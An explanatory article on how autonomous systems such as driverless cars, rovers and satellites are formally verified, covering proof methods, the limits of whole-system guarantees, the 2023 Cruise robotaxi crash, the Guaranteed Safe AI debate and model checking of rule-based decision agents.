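# Verifying autonomous systems: what can be proved about the parts and about the whole

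## What are the parts of an autonomous system, and what does verifying one mean?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that decides for itself how to achieve goals that people set. Examples include driverless cars, inspection drones, planetary rovers and some satellites. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) gives this definition and distinguishes autonomous systems from automated ones by how tightly their surroundings are controlled. A robot in an assembly plant may run all day without help, but it is automated because the plant strictly controls the conditions it can meet, so engineers can predict all its decisions in advance. A driverless car on a public road, by contrast, meets situations that nobody listed beforehand. According to *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013), engineers turn to autonomy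 when a place is too remote or dangerous for people, the work is too long or repetitive for them, or a response has to come faster than a person could manage.

An autonomous system consists of modules, separable parts with defined inputs and outputs. Verification means checking that a module, or the whole system, meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must do. Formal verification does this by mathematical proof or by exhaustive search of a model or program. No single method suits every module, so engineers use different methods to check the rules that choose a manoeuvre, the trained network that finds pedestrians in an image, and the brakes.

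### From a sensor reading to the brakes and back

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) when a pedestrian steps into its lane. A camera records an image as a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. The perception module turns those numbers into a short statement such as "pedestrian, 22 metres ahead". This module is usually learned, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data. Other software estimates the car's own position and speed. The decision module uses all this information to pick a manoeuvre, in this case stopping. The control module converts "stop" into brake pressure and keeps correcting the pressure as the measured speed falls. How the car slows then depends on its brakes, its tyres and the road. The pedestrian may hurry or freeze in response, so the next camera image depends partly on what the car did.

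The steps run at different speeds. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets approval rules for fully automated vehicles, divides the driving task by timescale. Operational functions, such as braking for a sudden hazard, work over milliseconds, while tactical functions, such as choosing a lane or overtaking, work over seconds. Choosing the destination is not part of the driving task.

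In Leahy and colleagues' sample requirement for this situation, a car that sees a pedestrian must stop at least ten feet (about 3 metres) away. The car needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/2*a* to stop, where *v* is its speed, *t* the delay before braking starts and *a* the deceleration. With a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, it covers 5 metres before braking and 10 metres while braking, so it stops about 7 metres short of the pedestrian. Every module affects that margin. Late perception shortens the 22 metres, slow computing lengthens the delay, and poor control or worn brakes reduce the deceleration.

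Developers state an operational design domain, the conditions in which they designed the system to work, such as road type, weather, area and time of day. ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), sets out a format for writing these conditions so that both people and machines can read them, but it doesn't cover how a vehicle should monitor them. The original 2022 text of the European Commission's regulation covers only vehicles that keep to a predefined area, drive a predefined route between two hubs, or park themselves in predefined facilities.

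Verification treats the operational design domain as an assumption. A proof that assumes daylight and dry asphalt does not cover night or ice. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) observe in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* that many deployed autonomous systems are reliable only within carefully defined limits of this kind. They do not treat this as a defect, since the limits often make deployment feasible and certifiable. But a safety claim is incomplete unless it states those limits.

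### Verification, validation and the specification

Engineers distinguish verification from validation, which checks whether the specification and the finished system meet the real need. According to *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation*, a section of NASA's systems engineering handbook, verification shows that a product complies with each "shall" statement in its requirements, while validation shows that it does its intended job in its intended environment.

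Verification checks a system against its written requirements, while validation checks it against the needs of users and bystanders. If a car must stop ten feet short of every pedestrian and always does, it passes verification. If this rule also makes it stop for people chatting at the kerb and block a junction until they leave, it fails validation. Proving that the car meets the requirement won't reveal this problem, because the requirement itself is at fault. The same test drive can be part of both checks.

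Writing the specification is a large part of the work. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a requirement that accidents occur less than once per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Nobody can check this directly before release, because collecting enough data would mean running unverified vehicles for a long time. For conventional systems, engineers instead derive reliability requirements for the sensors, actuators and control system that together would achieve the overall figure. They can then verify each derived requirement, but they also have to check the derivation. If it overlooks a cause of accidents, the vehicle can have too many accidents even though every module meets its requirements.

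### What a proof is about

The stopping-distance sum is a small proof about a model. If the car holds its speed until the brakes bite and then slows at a constant rate, the formula holds for every speed, delay and deceleration. The proof does not show that a real car behaves this way. Fisher, Cardoso and colleagues (2021) make the same point about control software in general in *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots*. Proofs about such software depend on mathematical models of the surroundings, and nobody knows exactly how inaccurate those models are for a distant or hazardous site.

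A proof can also be about the program itself. Fisher, Dennis and Webster did this for decision-making software by modifying a Java virtual machine, the program that runs Java code, so that it explores all the executions of the software. This avoids the errors that could arise in building an abstract model of the code first. But a proof that the braking code always commands full pressure when the measured distance drops below a threshold does not cover a wrong measurement or a worn brake pad that fails to respond.

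Properties also differ in scope. An open-loop property concerns a single run of a module, from one input to one output. For the perception module, it might be that changing the brightness of the pixels by up to 1% never changes the label of a given image from "pedestrian" to something else. A closed-loop property concerns the system over time, as its actions change what it senses next. For example, it might be that the car never comes within ten feet of a pedestrian.

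Neither kind of property implies the other. If the camera delivers ten images a second, the car in the example travels 1 metre further before braking for each missed detection, so it can miss the pedestrian three times in a row and still stop in time. A car whose perception module labels every image correctly can still hit someone because its brakes respond late. Researchers have separate tools for the two problems. Farrell and colleagues describe a competition for tools that check a trained network on its own, and a survey of tools for networks that act as controllers. For controllers, the specification concerns the states of a "plant model", where *plant* is the control engineer's word for the physical thing under control.

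### Five families of method

**Model checking** is exhaustive search. A tool starts from the initial states of a model or program, follows every possible next step and checks the property along the way. A diagram by Dennis shows a decision-maker with two rules: stop if there is an obstacle, and follow the path if there is one. Two yes-or-no facts give four cases, and when there is both an obstacle and a path, the rules conflict unless the programmer has set a priority. If the search finishes without finding a violation, the property holds for every behaviour of the model or program searched. If it finds one, the tool returns the steps that led there, which engineers can replay. If the search ran on a simplified model, they also need to check whether the real system could take those steps. Some searches never finish because the number of combinations grows so quickly, with twenty yes-or-no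 facts already giving more than a million at each moment.

**Theorem proving** uses deduction instead of search. A person and a program, or a program alone, derive the property step by step from stated assumptions, and a computer checks the steps. Because the derivation uses symbols, it can cover infinitely many cases, as the stopping-distance formula does. A completed proof guarantees the property only when its assumptions hold. If an attempt fails, the property may be false, or the prover may have missed a proof.

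**Reachability analysis** suits quantities that vary continuously. The engineer enters ranges instead of single values, and the tool computes every state the system could reach from them. If the car's speed is between 9.5 and 10.5 metres per second, the delay between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds, and the deceleration between 4.5 and 5.5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is between about 11 and 18.6 metres. If perception detects the pedestrian at 22 metres, the car meets the ten-foot requirement in every case. If it detects the pedestrian at 20 metres, the check fails because the car could stop less than 1.5 metres away.

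Tools can rarely compute the exact set of reachable states, so they compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains every state the model can reach and perhaps some it cannot. If this set contains no unsafe states, the model is safe. If it does contain some, the model may be unsafe, or the result may be a false alarm because the model can never reach those states. In the example, the calculation's worst case combines top speed with the weakest braking. That combination would never happen if the weakest braking occurred only on wet roads, where the car might never drive at top speed.

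**Simulation** runs the software, or a model of it, in an artificial world, one scenario at a time. Engineers can try many scenarios this way, including ones too dangerous to stage. Clean runs show only that the tested scenarios went well in the simulator, and Fisher and colleagues caution that simulation can miss rare combinations of circumstances, or corner cases. A simulated crash deserves investigation, but whether it would happen to the real car depends on how closely the simulated sensors, tyres and pedestrians resemble real ones.

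**Physical testing** uses the real machine and needs no model of it, but it is expensive, and developers generally leave it until the prototype is fairly mature. Passing a test shows that the system behaves correctly under the conditions of that test and perhaps others very like them. A failure is harder to dismiss than one from any other method because, unless the test equipment was at fault, the machine itself misbehaved.

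Regulators rely on the last two families. In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for driverless systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must use simulation, track testing and real-world trials to show that their systems are soundly designed and obey traffic rules, and must keep monitoring performance after release. The UN regulation was still pending in December 2026, because a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives governments six months to object.

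### Matching methods to layers

Fisher, Dennis and Webster observed that many autonomous systems have a layered architecture. They proposed dividing the work of verification by assigning a kind of analysis to each layer.

| Layer | What it contains | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | High-level choices: reasoning, planning, cooperation, dealings with people | Formal verification of a logical abstraction |
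| Control | Continuous control: control systems, neural networks, genetic algorithms | Mathematical analysis, with testing in simulated environments |
| Hardware | Real-world interaction: sensors, actuators, propulsion | Testing in real environments |

In an unmanned aircraft, the agent picks a destination and the autopilot flies there. The agent acts again only if the destination changes or something goes wrong. This division of work makes it practical to formally verify the agent. The control layer handles a huge and possibly infinite range of values, whereas the agent rarely uses exact sensor values. It receives alerts, such as whether a reading has crossed a threshold, and chooses among a limited number of options. A proof about the agent covers its choices but not their effects in the world.

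The scheme has no separate place for perception. It puts sensors in the hardware layer and neural networks in the control layer, yet in a modern car a neural network supplies the facts on which the agent acts. The place of planning is also unclear. The 2013 article lists it under the agent, but a year later Fisher told Muehlhauser (2014), in *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, that his group kept planners in separate lower-level modules and let the agent choose among their plans. They did this to keep the agent as small as possible, because proof methods scale badly. Fisher also conceded that his evidence for the spread of such architectures was anecdotal, since companies seldom disclose how their systems work inside.

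Dividing a system this way lets engineers use a different method on each module, provided they can join the results. In *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems*, Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues (2020) join them with contracts, which record what each module assumes and what it guarantees when those assumptions hold. But developers don't have to build in layers. Fisher and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, a monolithic system in which one neural network runs all the hardware. In 2021 they called such systems increasingly rare, but some current driving systems use one trained network to go from camera images to a planned path, replacing several layers.

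Farrell and colleagues note that symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules, are often easier to inspect and verify, while learned methods typically scale better. If a single network drives the car, engineers can still write down the ten-foot requirement and test the car against it. But the car may no longer have one module that passes "pedestrian, 22 metres ahead" to another, in which case engineers have no separate perception module to verify and no small set of decision rules to search.

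## Why is the whole system not proved safe in one piece?

A safety proof for a whole driverless car would be a single theorem stating that a car that starts in a safe state never does anything the requirement forbids, whatever happens on the road. Engineers would then not need to check modules separately and combine the results, and they could also verify a car that a single network drives from camera to steering. Nobody has proved such a theorem for a car on public roads. There are four obstacles, some harder to overcome than others. No model of an open road is complete, and people struggle to write down everything the car must do. Even with a model and a requirement, no algorithm can settle the question for every system that combines discrete switching with continuous motion, and there are too many combined states to search.

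### No model of an open road is complete

Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a miniature example of a closed-loop proof. A car at position *x* drives at speed *v* towards a stop sign at position *m*. It can brake at rate *b* or accelerate at rate *A*, and its controller chooses again at least every *ε* seconds. The requirement is that the car never passes the sign. The controller may always brake, but it may accelerate only when

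2*b*(*m* − *x*) ≥ *v*² + (*A* + *b*)(*Aε*² + 2*εv*).

This condition comes from the worst case, in which the car accelerates for the full *ε* seconds. The car covers *vε* + *Aε*²/2 in that time and reaches speed *v* + *Aε*, then needs another (*v* + *Aε*)²/2*b* to stop. The condition holds exactly when the distance to the sign is at least the sum of these two distances. If a car travelling at 10 metres per second can brake at 5 metres per second squared, accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, and makes a decision every tenth of a second, it may accelerate only if the sign is at least 11.4 metres ahead.

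The proof uses one inequality, *v*² ≤ 2*b*(*m* − *x*), which means the car can still stop in time. It holds at the start by assumption. Braking preserves it because *v*² + 2*bx* stays constant while the car slows at rate *b*. Accelerating preserves it because of the condition above. Whenever it holds, *m* − *x* cannot be negative, so the car has not passed the sign, however many choices the controller has made.

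Fulton and colleagues find three assumptions beneath proofs of this kind:

- The state of the world is available in symbols. Here the controller simply has the value of *m*, whereas a real car must work out from camera images that there is a stop sign and where it stands.
- The designer has a complete model of what every agent might do, including other road users. The model may leave choices open, but it may not leave any out.
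- The equations of motion are accurate enough to predict what each action does to distances and speeds. If ice cuts the braking rate below *b*, the condition for accelerating is wrong.

An open road makes all three harder. Leahy and colleagues point out that designers cannot model parts of the surroundings they do not know about, so they rely on expectations of what could happen. The surroundings may also change over time, sometimes because of the autonomous system itself.

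The standard way to handle unpredictable pedestrians is over-approximation, in which the model allows for everything a pedestrian could do. Suppose it lets anyone step off the kerb at any moment at 3 metres per second, a jogging pace. If the car starts braking half a second later and slows at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 2.5 seconds to stop from 10 metres per second, and in that time the pedestrian can cover 7.5 metres. To guarantee that it never touches anyone while moving, the car could not pass within 7.5 metres of a person on the pavement at that speed, which rules out driving that fast on most city streets. A tighter limit on how pedestrians move would let the car drive normally, but the proof would not cover a person who runs.

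This obstacle depends on where the system operates. On a fenced railway or in a warehouse closed to people, engineers can write limits that are both true and useful. On a city street, they have to give up one of those qualities or prove something narrower, such as what the decision module chooses given the information it has.

### The requirement is hard to state

People expect a human decision-maker to act reasonably, but Leahy and colleagues note that "reasonable" is hard to turn into requirements for a machine. A collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows what can go wrong when engineers try.

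Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running driverless taxis in the city. It later commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, and filed it with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). A pedestrian crossing against the signal walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the next one. A human-driven Nissan hit her at about 35 km/h and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which began braking a quarter of a second before it struck her at about 30 km/h. The car ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later it set off again and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h before stopping again.

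The car was following a rule when it set off. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose its response to a collision from factors such as the kind of road user involved, the place of impact and the apparent severity. Often the car pulled over out of traffic, and otherwise it stayed where it was. If the software had registered this collision as a frontal impact, it would have made an emergency stop, but it registered a side impact and ordered a stop in the outermost lane. Exponent traced the error to the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light and had only the woman's raised leg in view. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the spot and drove on. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

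Bad inputs explain part of this, since the rule would have kept the car still if the software had located the impact correctly. But the rule also let a car that had just hit someone move without first establishing where that person was. The software treated anything that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian when choosing a response, so it was handling the object as a person when it moved the car. Engineers could have proved that the car always pulls over after registering a side impact, but that proof would not have helped her.

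Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, concludes that a car should not move after a collision until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone underneath it. He also criticises the industry's term for the goal of such manoeuvres, "minimal risk condition". The term is defined only as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, so the remaining risk need not be minimal.

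Koopman finds a second problem with wording a few seconds earlier. While the woman was crossing the Cruise car's own lane, the car sped up from about 9 to 22 km/h because its learned prediction module predicted that she would be out of the way in time. California law requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to exercise "all due care" and to slow down or take other action to safeguard the pedestrian. Koopman thinks the car may have broken this rule. To prove that a car obeys it, an engineer would first have to replace "due care" with numbers.

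The collision also exposed a gap in the car's model of the road. The planning software checked whether the Nissan or the pedestrian would cross the car's own path, but not whether they would hit each other. Exponent doubted that the car could have avoided her even if it had reacted to the first impact. Koopman interprets Exponent's figures to mean that the car would have avoided her if it had braked when she entered the lane, 0.78 seconds before contact.

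Engineers can fix a requirement once they see the fault. Cruise changed the software so that the car would have stayed still, and recalled all 950 units. It estimated that a collision of this type with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The fleet had driven a little over five million miles, so road experience was unlikely to reveal the flaw before it hurt someone. A proof that the software followed the rule as written would not have revealed it either.

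### No algorithm can settle every hybrid system

A car is a hybrid system because it switches between modes, such as cruising and braking, and moves continuously within each one. The reachability problem is to decide whether a given hybrid system can ever get from its starting states to an unsafe one. This problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the correct answer in finite time for every hybrid system. Henzinger, Kopke, Puri and Varaiya showed in 1995 that it stays undecidable even when every variable but one is a plain clock and the other can switch between two rates.

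The whole system is not proved safe in one piece because a hybrid system can imitate a computer. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will halt. Minsky later showed that a machine with just two counters can run any program if it can add one to a counter, subtract one from it and test whether it is zero.

A hybrid system can imitate such a machine by storing a counter holding *n* as the value *x* = 1/2ⁿ, so 3 becomes 1/8. Subtracting one then means doubling *x*. To do this, the system enters a mode in which *x* shrinks at rate 1 while another variable, *y*, grows from zero at rate 2, and it leaves the mode when *x* reaches zero. At that point *y* holds twice the old value of *x* and replaces it as the counter's variable. If *y* grows at rate ½ instead, the value halves and the counter goes up by one. The counter is zero exactly when the value is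 1. Each line of the program becomes one or more modes, and the other counter's variable stays constant while one counter is updated. If the mode for "program halted" is labelled unsafe, the hybrid system reaches it exactly when the program halts, so an algorithm that decided reachability for all hybrid systems would also decide halting for all programs.

Some restricted classes escape the theorem, mostly because they stop variables from carrying this kind of information across a switch.

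| Class | Restriction | Why a car does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Timed automata | Every continuous variable is a clock, which the system can reset and compare with constants | Position and speed are not clocks |
| Initialised rectangular automata | Each variable's rate stays within constant limits in each mode, and a switch that changes those limits must reset the variable | Speed carries over when the car switches from cruising to braking |
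| Certain o-minimal hybrid systems | Motion can be more complex, but every switch resets all continuous variables regardless of their earlier values | Position and speed both carry over |

Another way around the problem is to prove less. The imitation needs unlimited precision, which no physical machine has. Gao, Avigad and Clarke showed in 2012 that the question becomes decidable for a wide range of systems if engineers limit the time and the number of switches and accept a small tolerance. The answer is then either that the system is safe or that a slightly disturbed version of it is unsafe.

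The theorem rules out a method that works every time, but it does not settle whether a particular car can be proved safe. The stop-sign model belongs to none of the classes in the table, because the car keeps its speed when it starts to brake, yet its proof takes a few lines once someone has found the right inequality. For larger models, finding the inequality is the hard part.

### The combined states are too many to search

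When modules run side by side, the numbers of their possible states multiply. If ten other road users can each be in any of 1,000 combinations of position and speed, the scene has 10³⁰ possible states, not counting those of the car's own software. A computer checking a billion states per second would need more than two thousand times the age of the universe to check them all.

*Open Challenges in the Formal Verification of Autonomous Driving* (Burgio, Ferrando and Villani, 2024) lists this exponential growth among the main limits on formal methods in vehicles. The usual remedies are to verify modules separately or to merge states that differ only in irrelevant ways, but both rely on simplifications that may hide a critical behaviour. The paper also describes a commercial obstacle. Competing companies supply many of a car's components and may not disclose how they work inside, so nobody may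 be able to write down the combined model.

The number of states is the weakest of the four obstacles. It rules out checking every state one by one, but a proof can avoid listing states, as the stop-sign argument does. This is harder to do for a learned perception module, because nobody has a short formula for which images contain a pedestrian.

### Is testing the only way to judge the whole?

In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2022) conclude that simulation and testing are the only feasible way to validate an entire autonomous system, whether engineers built it from explicit models or from data. One reason is size. Another is that they see no adequate framework for modelling systems such as traffic, where the number of agents keeps changing and what each vehicle may do depends on where it is on the map. They also don't think engineers can list every danger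 at design time and build a defence against each. They cite one catalogue that lists 176 types of hazard for autonomous vehicles.

Simulation avoids undecidability and the explosion of states because it does not have to cover every case. It still needs a model and a requirement. Sifakis and Harel's test architecture contains a model of the world and its agents, and a monitor that checks each run against formal specifications. The simulation will not include a pedestrian thrown from the next lane unless someone thought to add her. Sifakis and Harel also acknowledge that it is unclear how to define coverage for such tests, which for ordinary software can be measured as the share of a program's code that the tests have run. For that reason they reject the idea that a low risk per simulated mile is nearly a guarantee of safety.

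Fulton and colleagues object to relying on statistics alone because it would require an unrealistic amount of driving, and even a slight change to the car would force its developers to start collecting evidence again. But a proof about the stop-sign controller still holds after any change that leaves its assumptions true.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want guarantees for the whole system after all. They write about advanced AI in general, with autonomous vehicles as one example. Testers can miss serious failures, they argue, so developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should have to supply a quantitative guarantee. It would come from three components:

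- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings;
- a **safety specification**, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a **verifier**, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

"Guaranteed" here can mean that the certificate gives a proof, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that converges with more computation. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridge-building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and deeper theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

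Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone can soon build the world model for the most important threats. For the Perseverance rover's Mars landing, he notes, engineers used a verification tool to rule out failures from bugs in the onboard software, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. He cites an analysis in which software accounted for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so such a proof would not cover the other 80%. He adds that driverless cars have no formal guarantee against crashing, despite the money and lives at stake. Developers would also have to measure the starting conditions in great detail, and a buyer would have to check that the machine they receive matches the one in the proof, with no manufacturing defect or hidden backdoor.

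In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework moves the problem without solving it, because someone must still show that the world model matches the world. He would rather people worked directly on identifying threats.

The fullest reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, concedes that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that the model must be sound and need not be exact. For example, a model that places a temperature below 50 degrees can be correct without giving the exact value, and it doesn't need complete data about the starting state. The reply also denies that the programme promises a zero failure rate. It proposes handling the gap between model and reality with a runtime monitor, which hands control to a more cautious backup when observations stop matching predictions. Cryptographic checks would tie a proof to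 a particular machine, provided that people can trust the hardware.

The point about soundness is correct, and it answers Dickson's demand for complete physical simulation. But sound models give up some usefulness for safety. The reply's own example, a screen for synthetic DNA that rejects any sequence whose proteins might help a virus enter human cells, would also reject some useful gene therapies. The same trade-off kept the car 7.5 metres from the pavement. A backup also needs its own model and requirement. Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre was a backup, designed to make the car safer after a collision.

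The reply also narrows the programme's scope by recommending it for fields with solid science behind them, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and calling it less suitable where the outcome depends on individual people whose behaviour does not average out. A city street is such a place, although the reply elsewhere names autonomous vehicles as a current or near-term application. Dickson's scepticism therefore holds up for a whole car in open traffic.

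The main attempt to put these ideas into practice, the Safeguarded AI programme, has since changed direction. Dalrymple launched the programme, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds it. In an interview dated 28 November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had called off the selection of a team to develop a general-purpose workflow for safeguarded AI, the programme's second technical area. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page now lists that area as cancelled. ARIA also widened the programme's mathematical tools, which had narrowly targeted the control of physical machines, to areas including software and hardware verification.

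According to the current programme page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, the programme now focuses on tools and cybersecurity, and Dalrymple has become a technical adviser. ARIA presents the change as a response to the rapid advance of AI, not as a judgement on whole-system guarantees. Still, the programme has moved towards software and chips, where engineers can come much closer to writing down a complete model.

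### What AI-written proofs change

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* describes a toolkit with which fleets of AI agents would produce formally verified work at unprecedented speed and scale. AI systems already write computer-checked proofs of research mathematics, and proving software correct is taking less effort. AI helps most when a system has too many states to check one by one, because it can look for a proof that doesn't require checking each state. Undecidability limits AI systems like any other algorithm, so there will always be some hybrid systems that an AI system can't prove safe or unsafe. But it can search for an inequality that proves a particular model safe, and the proof checker will reject an inequality that doesn't.

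A proof checker, however, cannot compare the model or the requirement with the road. Dickson accepts that AI will help with proving, but he expects major help with modelling only from a superintelligence, which he thinks would come too late. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* predicts nearer-term assistants that suggest parts of a model and search for surprising consequences of a specification, while people audit the result. Such an assistant might have raised the question of what Cruise's car should do with a person underneath it, but it could not have shown the engineers that no other such questions remained.

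## What can be proved about the program that makes the decisions?

Engineers have the complete text of a program that chooses manoeuvres by explicit rules, but nobody has a complete model of an open road. Fisher, Dennis and Webster therefore proposed a narrower proof that covers the program's choices but not their effects. They put the high-level choices into a small rule-based agent and check every way it can run. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) gives the technical details and applies the method to rescue robots, satellites and a car's cruise control.

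### Beliefs, goals and plans

These agents follow the belief-desire-intention model. A belief is an entry in the program's store of information about itself and its surroundings, and it may be wrong. A desire is a long-term goal, and an intention is a goal the agent is currently pursuing. These are technical terms for data, so "the robot believes the square is empty" means only that the store contains that entry.

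The programmer writes plans. In the agent language Gwendolen, each plan has a trigger, a guard and a body. In one of the rescue robot's plans, the trigger is the goal of being able to leave the area. The guard requires that the robot believes it is in a square where it has seen nobody, and that another square remains unchecked. The body records the current square as empty and sends the robot to the unchecked one. Separate motor software carries out the movement.

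Because the program stores its beliefs and intentions explicitly, a specification can refer to them. Dennis and colleagues write specifications in temporal logic, where □ means "at every moment from now on" and ◇ means "at some moment from now on". They add **B** for "the agent believes" and **I** for "the agent intends". A conventional safety property is □¬bad, meaning nothing bad ever happens. They instead use □**B**¬bad, meaning the agent always believes nothing bad is happening. Checking this property does not require a detailed model of the world.

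### Checking every run

The method has four steps.

1. Engineers list every perception that can reach the agent. In the satellite, a separate program turns readings such as a fuel pressure of 65.3 into statements such as "thruster x is broken", so they can read the list off that program's code.
2. They replace the outside world with a generator that supplies these perceptions at random.
3. The model checker runs the agent. Wherever the generator makes a random choice, the checker splits the run into branches and follows each one.
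4. It tests the property along every branch. If a branch violates the property, the checker returns that run as a counterexample.

Agent Java PathFinder checks the agent's own code. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still recommends belief-desire-intention agents partly because their code can be checked directly, and adds that the check does not slow the robot because it is done before the robot operates.

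The generator also produces combinations that look impossible, such as the driver braking and accelerating at once in the cruise-control example. Dennis and colleagues point out that a faulty sensor could report this, so the extra cases may still be worth checking.

### The rescue robot

A robot searches a grid of three by three squares for a person buried in rubble. Whenever it consults its sensors, the generator reports either a person or no person. The property is

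□(**B** can_leave ⇒ (**B** found ∨ **B** area_empty)).

The checker confirmed that, for every sequence of sensor reports, the robot believes it can leave only if it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty.

The property holds even if the sensor is broken. A robot that passes over a survivor without detecting them records the square as empty, and it leaves once it has recorded all the other squares as empty too. To prove anything about the survivor, Dennis and colleagues have to assume that the sensor works, meaning that the robot believes it sees a person if and only if the two are in the same square. They also assume that the robot is always in the square where it believes it is, and that the person stays still.

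These assumptions turn a result about beliefs into one about the world. The checker had also proved that a robot that never believes it sees a person will eventually believe it has been in all nine squares. By the movement assumption, such a robot has been in all nine, including the person's. By the sensor assumption, it believed it saw the person there, which is a contradiction. So the robot finds the person. If the person can crawl, the argument fails, because they may move from an unchecked square to one the robot has already searched.

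No real detector meets the sensor assumption perfectly. Dennis and colleagues wanted to replace it with a statement such as "sensor data is correct 98% of the time" and derive a probability for the agent's behaviour, but in 2013 they left this to future work.

Even some claims about what a robot will come to believe cannot be proved from its program. Another robot lifts rubble until its sensors report that the person is clear, and no check of its program can show that the sensors will ever report this. The checker can show that once this robot believes there is a person at a certain spot, it will eventually either intend to free them or believe they are free.

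### A satellite and three rules of the air

The agent had to move its satellite into position in a formation in low Earth orbit. The satellite had thrusters along three axes, each with two fuel lines, so that the agent could switch lines if one burst. The developers had already tested the agent in simulation, where a "gremlin" program inserted hardware failures, and on a physical rig, where they pushed the satellites off course.

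Model checking still found that the agent had no suitable plan if it learned of a broken thruster after aborting a manoeuvre, or if a thruster it had just repaired reported a fault again. Fisher, Dennis and Webster also describe a bug in which the satellite could try to go to two places at once. Its goals and plans could interact in this way if an order to move elsewhere arrived while it was recovering from a fault. To find such bugs, a tester has to send the message at the right moment. Model checking can find them because it tries every moment at which the model allows new information.

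The checks took this long on a laptop of the time:

| What the check covered | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One satellite, no thruster failures | 33 | 10 s |
| One satellite, one thruster may fail | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| Lead agent moving four satellites from a square into a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min |
| One satellite, any of three thrusters may fail | 16,609 | 1 h 19 min |

The longest check proved a fairly weak property: if planning succeeds, the satellite eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that it has a broken thruster. When only one thruster could fail, Dennis and colleagues proved that the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position, provided its plans work and switching fuel lines fixes the fault. When they tried to state the same conditions for all three thrusters, the formula became too large for the checker to process in reasonable time.

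Fisher, Dennis and Webster took requirements for an unmanned aircraft from the Rules of the Air, which human pilots have to follow. The checker confirmed all three properties.

| Rule | Property of the agent |
|---|---|
| When two aircraft approach head-on and may collide, each turns right | If it believes an object is approaching head-on, it believes its direction is to the right |
| Near an aerodrome, aircraft make all turns to the left unless told otherwise | If it believes it is turning for navigation near an aerodrome and has had no other instruction, it does not believe its direction is to the right |
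| Aircraft do not taxi without permission | If it believes it is taxiing, it believes it has clearance |

The first two rules, read literally, conflict when aircraft meet head-on near an aerodrome. The formal version avoids this because its left-turn property covers only turns made for navigation. Before running the checker, an engineer has to write down how to resolve such cases, which pilots settle by judgement.

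### What "never knowingly" is worth

Fisher, Dennis and Webster's guarantee is that the agent never chooses an option it believes will lead to a bad situation. They compare this with how people judge one another. For example, a pilot acts safely if he or she considers the information available and competently chooses the safest option. Aircraft certification usually assumes that pilots will do this, but engineers can check whether an agent does.

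The guarantee rules out accidents in which the agent correctly believed an action was dangerous but its rules selected that action anyway. If an aircraft with a verified agent turns left into oncoming traffic, investigators can focus on whether the agent failed to detect the other aircraft or the controls failed to carry out its decision.

The guarantee does not cover false beliefs, because the checker never compares the agent's beliefs with the world. If the aircraft's agent mistakes another plane's taxi clearance for its own, it satisfies the taxiing property but breaks the rule. Cruise's software made the same kind of error when it registered a frontal collision as a side impact.

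A property can also hold only because the agent lacks a belief. Suppose engineers prove that a car never moves while it believes someone is underneath it. If no sensor or rule can ever produce that belief, the car passes the check however it behaves. A stricter property is that the car moves only if it believes *nobody* is underneath. A car that moves without forming that belief would then fail the check. The taxiing property already has this form, since it requires a belief that clearance exists and not just the absence of a refusal. The stricter property still depends on the belief being true.

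Even if an agent correctly believes there is danger, it may not make the robot safe in time. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) used an agent with a single plan to oversee a nuclear inspection robot whose navigation software nobody had verified. The robot had to stop immediately when it detected an obstacle within 5 centimetres. Their checker cannot express deadlines, so they proved that whenever the agent believes it is too close, it *eventually* believes it has stopped. At 1 metre per second, a robot covers 5 centimetres in a twentieth of a second. The plan also adds the belief "stopped" itself, right after sending the stop command, so the property could hold even if the robot's brakes had failed.

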